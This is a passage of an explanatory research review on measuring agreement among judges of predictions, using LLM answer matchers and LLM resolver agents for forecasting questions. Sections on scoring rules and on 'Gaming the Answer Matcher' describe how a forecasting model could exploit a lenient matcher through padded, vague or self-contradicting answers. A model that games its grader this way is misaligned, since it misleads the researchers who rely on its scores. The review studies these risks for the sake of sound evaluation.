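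The judges agree on 70 (95%) of the 74 predictions to which both gave a definite verdict. When "cannot be decided" counts as a third verdict, they agree on 76 of all 100 predictions, and kappa falls from 0.87 to 0.58 if each kind of disagreement is equally common in both directions. The 79% agreement that Lehner and colleagues reported also covers only the events on which both raters gave a definite answer, so it leaves out disagreements about whether an answer was possible.

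"Cannot be decided" is different from a blank, which means that the judge never considered the claim. It also doesn't belong in the middle of an ordered scale, where the graders of Kurzweil's predictions had to put it. A weighted measure would count it there as halfway between true and false, even though a judge who can't find the evidence hasn't judged the claim half true. A study can report alpha for the ordered verdicts alone and a separate figure for how far the judges agree on which claims are undecidable.

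### How many claims need two judges

With 100 claims, an agreement rate of 85% has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 78% to 92%.

Zapf and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for calculating confidence intervals for kappa and alpha. A program draws 100 claims at random from the original 100, keeping each claim's verdicts together and allowing the same claim to be drawn more than once. It calculates kappa for that sample, repeats the process at least a thousand times, and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining results give a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for the mixed set and −0.1 to 0.4 for the mostly-No set. If several claims depend on one event, the program should draw them as a group, because they are not separate tests of the judges.

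Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many claims. Estimating agreement near 85% to within 5 points takes about 200 double-judged claims. Estimating kappa to within 0.1 takes about 250 claims like those in the mixed set, but about 660 like those in the mostly-No set, because so few of those get a yes. In simulations by Zapf and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were more trustworthy with 200 items than with 50, but the simulations did not include sets in which one verdict is rare.

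Testing whether kappa differs from a set value takes fewer cases. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans, needed only 59 to test kappa against 0.50. That would be enough to rule out mediocre agreement if the true agreement is very good, but not to measure kappa precisely.

### Whether fact-checkers give the same rating

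Professional fact-checkers do much the same work as a judge resolving a claim. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three fact-checkers researched the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's software had flagged as worth checking, and rated each as true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. On average, a pair of fact-checkers therefore agreed on about 63% of the articles (0.493 + 0.420 / 3), and Fleiss's kappa was 0.38. The fact-checkers also scored each article's accuracy numerically, and their scores correlated less for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69).

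A comparison of published fact-checks looks much more favourable. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of them (69.6%). The researchers then looked for the reason behind each of the other 228 and concluded that only one was a real contradiction:

| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
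|---|---|
| Snopes has a more detailed rating scale | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different things | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One organisation checked earlier, when there was less evidence | 13 |
| Contradiction | 1 |

The contradiction was about a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to include any American.

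The organisations contradicted each other on only one of 749 claims, but the 59 differences in focus also matter to someone who needs a single verdict. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed about the scope of a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it False, while PolitiFact called it Mostly False because members' office budgets had gone up. If we leave out the cases where the claims themselves differed, the mismatched scales and the early checks, 581 claims remain, and the organisations gave the same rating to 521 of them, or 90%. Even this may overstate how often independent judges would agree, because fact-checkers can read each other's work, and PolitiFact cited Snopes's article in one of the cases.

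Fact-checkers seem to agree more about whether a statement is false than about how false it is. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's and *The Washington Post*'s ratings of Donald Trump's statements. The *Post*'s database of false and misleading statements contained only one of the 64 that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true. For the 109 statements that both had graded by degree, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.45. Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection got the *Post*'s worst rating, but PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land. The near-complete agreement on falsehood is weaker evidence than it looks because the *Post*'s database left out true statements, so it can't be used to measure how often the *Post* would have accepted a statement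 that PolitiFact rejected.

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and more research can reduce them. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), members of the public rated news items from "not misleading at all" to "false or extremely misleading". When they searched for evidence or received some to read, they reached a consensus at one end of the scale on many more items.

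### Whether one sentence follows from another

Natural language inference, a task studied in language processing, is a simpler version of deciding whether known facts fit a claim. An annotator reads two sentences and says whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither.

Disagreement on this task doesn't seem to come only from carelessness, which would make answers cluster around one value as more people respond. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, the researchers held back ten ratings per pair and tried to predict them from the rest, using either one cluster of answers or several. Most pairs had one cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second one, and the extra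 clusters generally helped predict the held-back ratings. In one pair, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

More context didn't help people agree. In a further experiment, the spread of ratings rose from 0.34 when people saw single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with whole paragraphs. The researchers call this exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to read. But it suggests that the surrounding text won't always show what a claim means as clearly as it did for Heinlein's promise about space travel.

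Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 answers per example. For two of their datasets, they chose examples on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one in 25% of the examples from one dataset and 32% from the other. One example describes a woman wearing headphones. Three of the original annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the new 100 thought the sentence left this open, so the larger panel corrected an unrepresentative small one. In another example, a person glides with a parachute, and the question is whether the person is "falling to safety". The new answers split 50 to 50, so asking more people made the disagreement clearer but didn't resolve it.

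These annotators typically spent 10 to 13 seconds on an example, far less than a careful judge would spend on a claim, and the researchers had picked difficult examples. The results show that a large panel can stay divided, but we can't use them to estimate how often judges of AI predictions would be divided.

### Why agreement does not show correctness

Suppose every claim in the mixed set has one correct verdict. Ruth or Daniel must be wrong on each of the 15 claims they split on, so their average accuracy can't exceed 92.5%. But they could both be wrong on any number of the 85 claims they agree on, so their agreement rate guarantees very little accuracy.

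Judges make the same mistake when they rely on the same faulty news report or misread a claim in the same way. Precise rules can also lead every judge to the same misleading verdict, as they did with the North Korean missile contract. To measure correctness, a researcher needs reference verdicts from a source with better evidence or more time.

### Telling careless judging from a claim with two good readings

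*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides judging errors into three parts: the difficulty of the item, lasting differences between judges, and one-off slips. The paper illustrates the last two with claims that people must label true, false or unverifiable. Two judges show a lasting difference if one always rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures while the other, who has medical knowledge, always accepts it. A judge has made a slip if they say one day that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and another day that it isn't.

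A researcher can separate these by giving a judge some of the same claims again, preferably weeks later and mixed in with new ones. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) measured its annotators' consistency this way, but with only five repeated questions, so a single slip would change the result by 20 percentage points. A judge who repeats a verdict is probably not guessing, but may not know the facts or may just remember the earlier answer.

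Written reasons help identify mistaken judgments. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the annotators saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and said whether each explanation made sense. They rejected about 11% of their own explanations. For example, one annotator had written that newspaper inserts could cost as much as $5, although the text gave a price of "5 or 6 cents". All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected that explanation.

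Agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that their own annotators no longer supported. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted, but that increase is partly automatic because the procedure removes unpopular answers. The annotators may also have changed their minds to match the group. After annotators reviewed their own labels, each pair still had an average of 1.5 different labels, so correcting mistakes did not leave one answer for every pair.

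The most direct test for ambiguity is Chalmers's test for verbal disputes. The researcher asks both judges to decide the claim on the strict reading and then on the charitable one. Ruth and Daniel would agree about the translators both times, so carelessness did not cause their original disagreement.

A researcher can combine these checks with control claims whose answers are obvious. Nie and colleagues mixed such items into the work and blocked anyone who got more than a quarter of them wrong.

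| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A judge misses several control claims | Carelessness, or a misunderstanding of the instructions |
| A judge reverses a verdict and rejects the original reason | A slip |
| Both judges repeat their verdicts but cite different facts | Missing or conflicting evidence |
| Both cite the same facts, and agree once the reading is fixed | A claim with two good readings |
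| Both cite the same facts, and still disagree under a fixed reading | A reading that leaves too much to discretion, such as "most of the work" |

The researcher should also run these checks on a random sample of the claims the judges agreed on. When most verdicts are "no", careless judges will often agree by chance. Even careful judges may have reached the same verdict for incompatible reasons.

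## Using language models to decide whether an answer matches the outcome

Judging is simplest when the outcome is known and the judge only has to decide whether a forecaster's answer means the same thing. Even then, a program that compares letters may reject "the FBI" when the correct answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", as Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a large language model that gives a verdict on a text. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses an "Equality Checker LLM" to grade answers to 1,000 open questions in one of its tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

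### How answer matching works

Answer matching means deciding whether a free-form answer means the same as a known correct answer. For the earlier question about Ukraine's next prime minister, it works like this:

1. The forecasting model receives the question, with no list of candidates.
2. It answers "Svyrydenko" and gives a probability.
3. The researchers take a reference answer, "Yulia Svyrydenko", from a news report of the appointment.
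4. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the forecaster's answer, along with instructions that define a match.
5. The matcher returns 1 for a match or 0 for no match.

The instructions in step 4 decide many of the doubtful cases. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) requires an answer to contain at least as much information as the reference, so the answer "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. Paraphrases count, and a number must be within 1% of the reference. The matcher in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) decides whether the two answers are "equivalent". Its instructions treat "ten" as 10 and 180 minutes as 3 hours, but have no rule for an answer that is more specific than the reference. Two good matchers could therefore give opposite verdicts on "Labrador"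 just because their instructions differ.

A sensible rule can also fail in cases its author didn't have in mind. If the reference answer is the year 2027 and the forecaster says 2030, they differ by only 0.15%, so the 1% rule would count them as a match. A capable model would probably not treat a year as a measurement, but it is safer to rule this out in the instructions.

A matcher is given the correct answer and doesn't need to know it already, which makes its job much easier than judging an answer without a reference. Chandak and colleagues compared the two tasks on MATH, a set of mathematics problems where a rule-based program can establish the right verdict. They used Scott's pi to measure how well each model's verdicts agreed with the right ones. Scott's pi works like Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from the graders' average share of "correct" verdicts. DeepSeek v3, a model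 with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer. On questions from other subjects, more than 80% of the errors strong models made without a reference came from accepting wrong answers.

When a problem has many correct solutions, matching an answer to a reference can be harder than checking the answer directly. For example, if the task is to draw a network with a certain property, checking for the property can be much simpler than working out whether the drawing is equivalent to a reference drawing.

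### How far matchers agree with people

Two of the researchers also hand-graded answers written in ordinary language. They judged 800 responses to MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and 792 responses to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close.

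This result applies only to clear questions. Chandak and colleagues kept the questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the 198 from GPQA Diamond. The human graders also followed nearly the same rules as the matchers, so the agreement between them shows that models can apply those rules, but not that the rules are right.

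Other tests on short answers have had similar results. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same 400 answers. The model's kappa was 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other, and the kappa between the two people was 0.95. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared two models as graders, and they agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. In most of the disagreements, one model chose "partially" or "other" and the second gave a definite verdict, so agreement would probably be lower on a set with more half-right answers.

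*KCSAT-ML* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade exam answers, including 70,431 that a program could also check because the correct answers were whole numbers. GPT-5 and the program agreed on 99.31% of these. In 351 of the 483 disagreements, GPT-5 accepted an answer that the program rejected, which is a tendency towards leniency, although the paper reports no systematic tendency either way. Those 351 cases are only 0.5% of the answers checked both ways, and the program may have been wrong in some of them.

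A matcher can't make up for a reference answer that is wrong or incomplete. One forecasting question in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* asks in which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% by September 2025. If the government buys stakes in two companies and the reference names only one, the matcher will reject a correct forecast of the other. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds this fault in judges that see only a reference answer, and notes that averaging several judges can't remove an error they all share. A researcher needs more evidence to find the second company, perhaps from an AI agent that searches for it.

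### Matching forecasts

Chandak and colleagues used answer matching to train and test their forecasting model. A small Qwen3 model graded the answers during training, and Llama 4 Scout graded them in the final tests. Changing matchers kept the forecaster from scoring well in the final tests by exploiting weaknesses specific to the training matcher. The researchers also checked the model's answers to 207 questions by hand, using answers from before and after training. The two matchers agreed with each other on about 97% of grades, and the researchers agreed with them on more than 95%.

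An error rate of up to 5% is small, but some of the improvements researchers want to measure are also small. In one of the paper's experiments, training raised accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%. The matcher's mistakes would mostly cancel out if they were the same before and after training, but if it wrongly accepted more answers because of the trained model's style, that could produce a gain of this size by itself.

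The answers were also about as easy to match as answers to forecasting questions can be. Most had one to three words, and the researchers removed numeric answers. About 45% of the answers in the training data were people's names and another 20% were locations. The researchers left out long-form forecasts because "it is unclear how to grade these".

A name is usually either right or wrong, but a paragraph can be partly right, partly wrong and incomplete, so the matcher has to decide which parts are essential. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge compared answers to legal questions with official ones and agreed with human graders on 88.3% of them. It accepted very few answers that the humans rejected (0.9% of the total) but rejected 15% of those that they accepted (10.8% of the total). Some of the answers that only the judge rejected were accurate but left a detail unspecified. The humans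 agreed well with each other (kappa 0.88), so the difference was probably due mainly to the model's strictness.

Language models have more trouble judging longer reasoning. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same grade for the quality of a student's proof 86.7% of the time. A language model agreed with the graduates 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7%. It often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily, and it sometimes marked students down for taking a different approach from the instructor's. A model could similarly mark down a forecast essay that predicts the right event for reasons the reference doesn't mention. A researcher can avoid much of this problem by splitting the essay into separate predictions and matching each one, although people also disagree about where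 to split a text, as the graders of Kurzweil's book did.

### The scoring rule and lenient judges

In the forecasting system, each forecast consists of one answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its score is:

1 − (q − 1)² if the answer matches the reference

−q² if it does not

Chandak and colleagues derived this score from the Brier score for questions with many possible answers. They assumed the forecaster gives probability q to its answer and zero to every other answer, and they added 1 so that a forecast with q = 0 always scores 0. The assumption is a simplification, because a forecaster that considers a second answer almost as likely gets no credit for it.

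If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected score is:

p[1 − (q − 1)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

As with the ordinary Brier score, the forecaster does best by stating q = p. The expected score is then p², which is highest when the forecaster names the answer that seems most likely.

The rule gives a forecaster little reason to try hard questions, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of only 0.01. When the researchers trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding an extra point for each correct answer reduced this to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so reporting honest probabilities still gives the best expected score.

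A forecaster's score depends on whether the judge accepts its answer, and a lenient judge accepts some wrong answers. Suppose a forecaster has a 40% chance of being right, and the judge accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The chance that the judge accepts its answer is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, or 55%.

| Stated probability | Expected score with an accurate judge | Expected score with the lenient judge |
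|---|---|---|
| 40% (honest) | 0.160 | 0.280 |
| 55% | 0.138 | 0.303 |

The lenient judge rewards the forecaster for overstating its confidence by 15 percentage points, while a strict judge rewards understating it. If a judge rejects 15% of right answers, as the one in *Beyond Case Law* did, a forecaster with an 80% chance of being right gets the best expected score by saying 68%.

Training a model with a lenient judge can also teach it to give vague answers instead of specific ones. Suppose the model gives Svyrydenko a 40% chance of becoming prime minister but is 90% sure that the job will go to someone in the current cabinet. An accurate judge would reject "a member of the cabinet" because it names nobody. If a lenient judge accepts it whenever it is true, the vague answer has an expected score of 0.81, while the name has only 0.16.

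### Answers that are hard to match

Another question in the forecasting data is which country will host COP30, the United Nations climate conference of November 2025. The reference answer is "Brazil". Under the rule that an answer must contain at least as much information as the reference, "South America" is too broad to match, while the more specific "Belém, Brazil" matches. "Rio de Janeiro, Brazil" also matches, although the conference took place in Belém, which is reasonable because the question is only about the country. If the city matters, the question writer should ask for it and include it in the reference answer.

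A hedged answer should match only if it is still specific. "Probably Brazil" names one country, and the matcher can ignore "probably" because the stated probability already expresses the doubt. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example, a physics question about how the wavelengths of light from a certain lithium ion compare with those from hydrogen. A plain answer was that they are one-ninth as long. A deliberately vague answer was that they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number". Lithium's atomic number is 3, so a charitable reader could work out the factor of 9. The matcher should still reject the vague answer, because "often" and "related to" would fit several other factors too.

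The instructions that Chandak and colleagues wrote for academic tests allow an answer to include "additional possible correct answers". They also bar the matcher from assessing whether an answer is correct, so it has no good way to check the additional ones and might accept "Brazil or Colombia". If a forecaster gives Brazil a 50% chance and Colombia 30%, naming both would raise its best expected score from 0.25 to 0.64. For forecasts, the instructions should count a list of alternatives as no match.

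Khatore and colleagues tested whether such tactics work on four matchers. They had models pad their answers, give several vague answers when unsure, or state the correct answer first and contradict it later. These tactics usually lowered the scores. The main exception was Gemma 2 2B, a very small matcher that accepted every answer in some sets. Yes/no verdicts also seemed harder to exploit than scores between 0 and 1, but the comparison exaggerates the difference by counting even a 0.1 rise in score as a success. The results are encouraging, but the models used the same few tactics throughout. A forecaster in training gets thousands of verdicts, so it has many more chances to discover what a matcher will accept.

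Sometimes a model gives the correct answer but makes an error in its reasoning. One question asked who would give Harvard a week to hand over records about its exchange visitor programme. The forecasting model answered "Marco Rubio" with a probability of 0.7, which was correct and scored 0.91. In its reasoning, the model falsely stated that Rubio was already Secretary of State in 2024. The answer should still match, because the question asked only who would act. If a claim includes a reason, such as "the minister will resign because of ill health", the reason is one of its conditions and belongs in the reference answer.

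### Which evidence of inconsistency applies to matching

Much of the evidence that LLM judges are unreliable comes from asking them how good a response is, or which of two is better. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two good responses to each of 29 tasks, and repeated every comparison 50 times. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models judge the same material three times. *MÖVE* (2026), a German test of AI for public administration, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 responses per task ten times. Of the judgments in these three studies, *MÖVE*'s score for factual correctness is the closest to deciding whether an answer matches the outcome.

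| Possible problem | Evidence from judging quality | Evidence from matching or similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the judge repeats the task | 13.6% of runs differed from the judge's usual verdict (Yagubyan); the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases on one test (*Rating Roulette*) | The 95% interval for the average factual correctness score was only 0.009 wide (*MÖVE*) |
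| Verdict depends on the wording of the instructions | Rewording changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases (Yagubyan) | Asking for a score from 0 to 1 generally gave higher results than asking for yes or no (Khatore and colleagues) |
| Verdict depends on the order of the responses | One judge preferred the first response in 21 of 29 tasks, the other in 17 (Yagubyan) | No direct equivalent, because there are no two rival answers |
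| Different models give different verdicts | The two judges agreed on 22 of 29 tasks (Yagubyan) | Agreement of about 97% and 98% on short answers |

The figures for quality are a poor guide to matching. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of responses that were almost equally good, so a judge may have had little basis for choosing between them. On knowledge questions, the judges departed from their usual verdict less than 5% of the time. Both judges were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

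The instructions affect matching because they define what counts as a match. The order in which the answers appear is a smaller concern. When a language model judges which of two responses is better, a researcher can swap them to test whether order affects the judgment. But swapping the reference with the forecaster's answer would change the question, because an answer of "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog" but not the reverse.

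Repeating the task can remove some random variation. At the normal temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. Yagubyan also set the temperature to zero, which cut the share of unusual verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

Running a judge model several times doesn't correct a mistake it makes every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave the same rating on all three runs for 97.3% of responses, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, but Llama's ratings agreed less with human ratings. On mathematics, they had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.03).

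Judges may also favour answers from their own model. Yagubyan acknowledges that this could explain part of the apparent preference for the first response, because one of the judges had written some of the responses it compared. In matching, Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of this bias when they ranked models with three matchers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* also found that Gemini agreed with people about equally well on its own answers and on GPT-4o's. But a kappa of about 0.95 implies only about five disagreements in each set of 200 answers, too few to reveal a slight bias. Using a matcher from a different developer is a simple precaution.

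### When both verdicts are reasonable

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, which assumes that each case has one right verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show how this assumption can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. A person who thinks yes and no are both reasonable still has to pick one, and a model may pick the other.

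Suppose 20 out of 100 answers could reasonably be judged either yes or no, and the human graders say no to all 20. Matcher A says yes to those 20 and is right about the other 80. Matcher B says no to the 20 but gets 10 of the other 80 wrong. A agrees with the graders on 80% of the answers and B on 90%, so B looks better even though only B made mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting graders mark every verdict they consider reasonable. By that standard, A gets 100% and B gets 90%.

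The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the recommended method. The tasks involve rating qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, on which reasonable people often disagree. Such disagreement should be rare when the reference answer is "Brazil", but it would be common for a prediction that AI will have "replaced" a publisher's translators.

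### How to validate a matcher

The researcher should first fix the exact model version, the instructions and the temperature, and save them with the results. Companies can change or withdraw models they run on their own servers, so a model the researcher can download and keep is easier to check later.

Next, the researcher runs the matcher several times on every answer and runs a second model once. An answer is borderline if the verdict changes between runs or models, or if the answer is hedged, lists alternatives, or is broader or narrower than the reference. The rest are clear. Two people then label a sample from each group, working alone and without seeing the matcher's verdicts. They may mark both verdicts as reasonable.

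The sample should contain many borderline answers, because a random one might include too few to learn from. But its error rate will then be too high to describe the whole set. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) gives this warning about its own 500 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, which deliberately included many difficult passages. The solution is to weight each group by its real size. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 answers are clear and 1,000 are borderline:

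| Group | Share of all answers | Answers labelled | Matcher's mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Borderline | 10% | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The matcher made 41 mistakes in 300 answers, or 13.7%, but its estimated error rate on the whole set is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, because 90% of the set is clear answers, where it made only one mistake in 100. This estimate is uncertain, since one mistake in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5% on clear answers, which would put the overall rate near 7%. The researcher should therefore label more of the clear answers than seems necessary.

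The report should also count lenient and strict mistakes separately, since they have opposite effects on a forecaster's incentives. In the Pali study, a panel of language models gave exactly the same label as the human expert on only 72.4% of the passages, but it caught 97.4% of the passages in which the expert found an error. Its main fault was flagging too many good translations as having minor errors.

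If the researcher rewrites the instructions after seeing these mistakes, the new version needs to be tested on a fresh sample, because it would look better than it is on the answers that prompted the changes. A new kind of answer also needs a new sample, since doing well at judging names is weak evidence of doing well at judging paragraphs.

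## Using language models to find out what happened

A matcher can only compare a forecast with an outcome that somebody has already established. When nobody has, a researcher can use a resolver agent, a language model that searches for evidence and then resolves the claim. This can save a lot of work, since at the expert's average of 13 minutes per question, one person would have needed about 325 hours to resolve all 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated. But a resolver agent can go wrong in more ways than a matcher, because it has to find the right evidence as well as interpret it.

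### How a resolver agent works

One of those questions was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road safety programme on its awards pages between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The agents had to answer it in January 2026. A careful agent would take these steps:

1. Read the criteria. Only a listing on the department's awards pages counts, so a press release about the awards is not enough.
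2. Search for those pages, and for reports that might help to find or interpret them.
3. Check that each source is one the criteria allow.
4. Check the dates. In January the live page may include awards that the department added after the deadline. The agent needs a copy from within the period, which it might find in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.
5. Decide, or annul the question if no permitted evidence can settle it.

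Depending on its instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right period. Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked at the current page and gave its verdict after seeing a "last updated" date within the period, even though that date doesn't show what was changed.

The researchers told the agents to interpret the criteria very literally. This suits a question with carefully written criteria, but for a loosely worded prediction it would mean choosing the strict reading. Each agent also had to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost a lot of money on the question, with links and the exact text of every search. In a separate field, it had to assume it had made one subtle mistake and say where that might be. A human reviewer can then repeat the searches and start with the weakest step.

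UMA, whose token holders vote on Polymarket's disputes, divides the work among several programs. UMA (2025) describes a "router" that sorts questions by type. If a question is about a cryptocurrency price or a sports score, another program writes a short script that fetches the number from a database. Other questions go to the search service Perplexity. An "overseer" then checks the answer and can send it back with a hint about a problem, such as a missing citation or a wrong time zone. The possible verdicts are Yes, No, 50-50 and "Too Early". After four failed attempts, the system returns "Too Early", waits five minutes and tries again.

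The overseer also rejects an answer if the market price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite one. This check catches some errors, such as a faulty price feed, but it makes the verdict depend partly on what traders expect. A researcher who used these verdicts to test how accurate market prices are would partly be checking the prices against themselves.

### Three agents and a tiebreaker

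Bosse and colleagues gave every question to three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, two with the same instructions and one with different ones. If the three disagreed, an agent based on Opus 4.5 broke the tie. This happened on 131 of the 1,499 questions (8.7%). The two agents with the same instructions disagreed on 70 questions, and each of them disagreed with the third on about 100. Rerunning a model with different instructions therefore exposes more of its doubtful verdicts than rerunning it with the same ones.

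When two of the Gemini agents agreed and the third did not, Opus chose the answer the two shared 74% of the time. It rejected their shared answer on just over 30 questions, about 2% of the whole set.

The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled five. The expert found four errors in a sample of 100, including two questions that the system should have annulled. The researchers estimate from this sample that the error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

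The overall error rate doesn't show how rarely the system annulled questions that needed it. The researchers estimated that 1.1% to 8.4% of the questions, or 16 to 126, needed annulling. The system annulled only five, so even at the low end it missed about two-thirds of them.

All five annulments came from Opus, which saw only the questions that had split the Gemini agents. The Gemini agents would have annulled no questions by majority vote. The researchers blame Gemini's tendency to accept a search result without checking whether the criteria allow the source. The instructions may have made this worse, because they call for a verdict of Yes or No and don't offer annulment. It would be better to offer "cannot be resolved" as a third verdict, and to have a second model check some unanimous cases too.

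*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can think of questions whose answers would help to forecast a larger event. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolves the questions. It first classifies each question as resolvable or not, then gives the outcome and the date on which enough evidence appeared. People checked about 20 questions from each of eight models and found that the agent had the right outcome for 96.9% of them, and both the outcome and the date right for 92.6%. The checkers read the agent's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

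### Proving that something did not happen

Most of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved No, which often requires the agent to establish that something didn't happen. One question was whether the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs the country's sanctions, would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list under either of two executive orders before the end of 2025. The Gemini agents got this wrong because they took a lack of search results as proof that the office had not done so.

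The same reasoning works well for events that would be widely reported. If the United States had attacked Greenland, an agent would certainly find reports of it. An addition to a sanctions list can go almost unnoticed, so finding no reports is much weaker evidence that it didn't happen.

Let p be the chance that an event happened, as judged before the search, and r the chance that the search would find a report of it if it did. If there are no false reports, then after an unsuccessful search:

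chance that it happened = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 30%, roughly the share of these questions that resolved Yes. If the search would find 99.9% of such events and it finds nothing, the chance that the event happened is 0.04%. If it would find only half of them, the chance is 18%, so an agent that answers No when it finds nothing will be wrong almost one time in five.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), a student thesis at Yale, describes the same mistake in other models. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host the television show *Saturday Night Live* during its 51st season. He did, but all three models in the test answered No. The search had returned ten documents that listed hosts, and none mentioned Powell. Some of the documents were older than the announcement that he would host,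 so their lists may have been correct when they were written.

Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. It did, but the search found only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly reasoned that a forecast doesn't show that the index rose that high, but then answered No, even though the forecasts weren't evidence for that answer either. Kota's instructions allowed only Yes or No and told them to use their best judgment if the evidence was ambiguous, so the models couldn't report that the evidence was missing.

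An agent can prove that something did not happen if it finds a source that would certainly have recorded the event and sees no record of it there. For the sanctions question, the agent could compare copies of the sanctions list from the start and end of the period and count the new names. But such lists are often in databases, and Bosse and colleagues found that most agents they knew of had trouble filling in forms, clicking to load more of a page, and extracting figures from long PDF files. Newer agents are probably better at this, but a researcher should still check that the agent opened the list and didn't rely on a news story about it.

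Some events have no complete record. The researchers mention a question about whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing, or publish a tender, for an East African extension of Blue-Raman, an undersea cable. An agent could search the official registers of tenders, but a financing agreement might not appear in any of them. The question's author can avoid this by counting only an agreement that appears in a named register. Otherwise, the agent should say where it looked and how likely an agreement was to be reported there.

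### Agreeing with a contested vote

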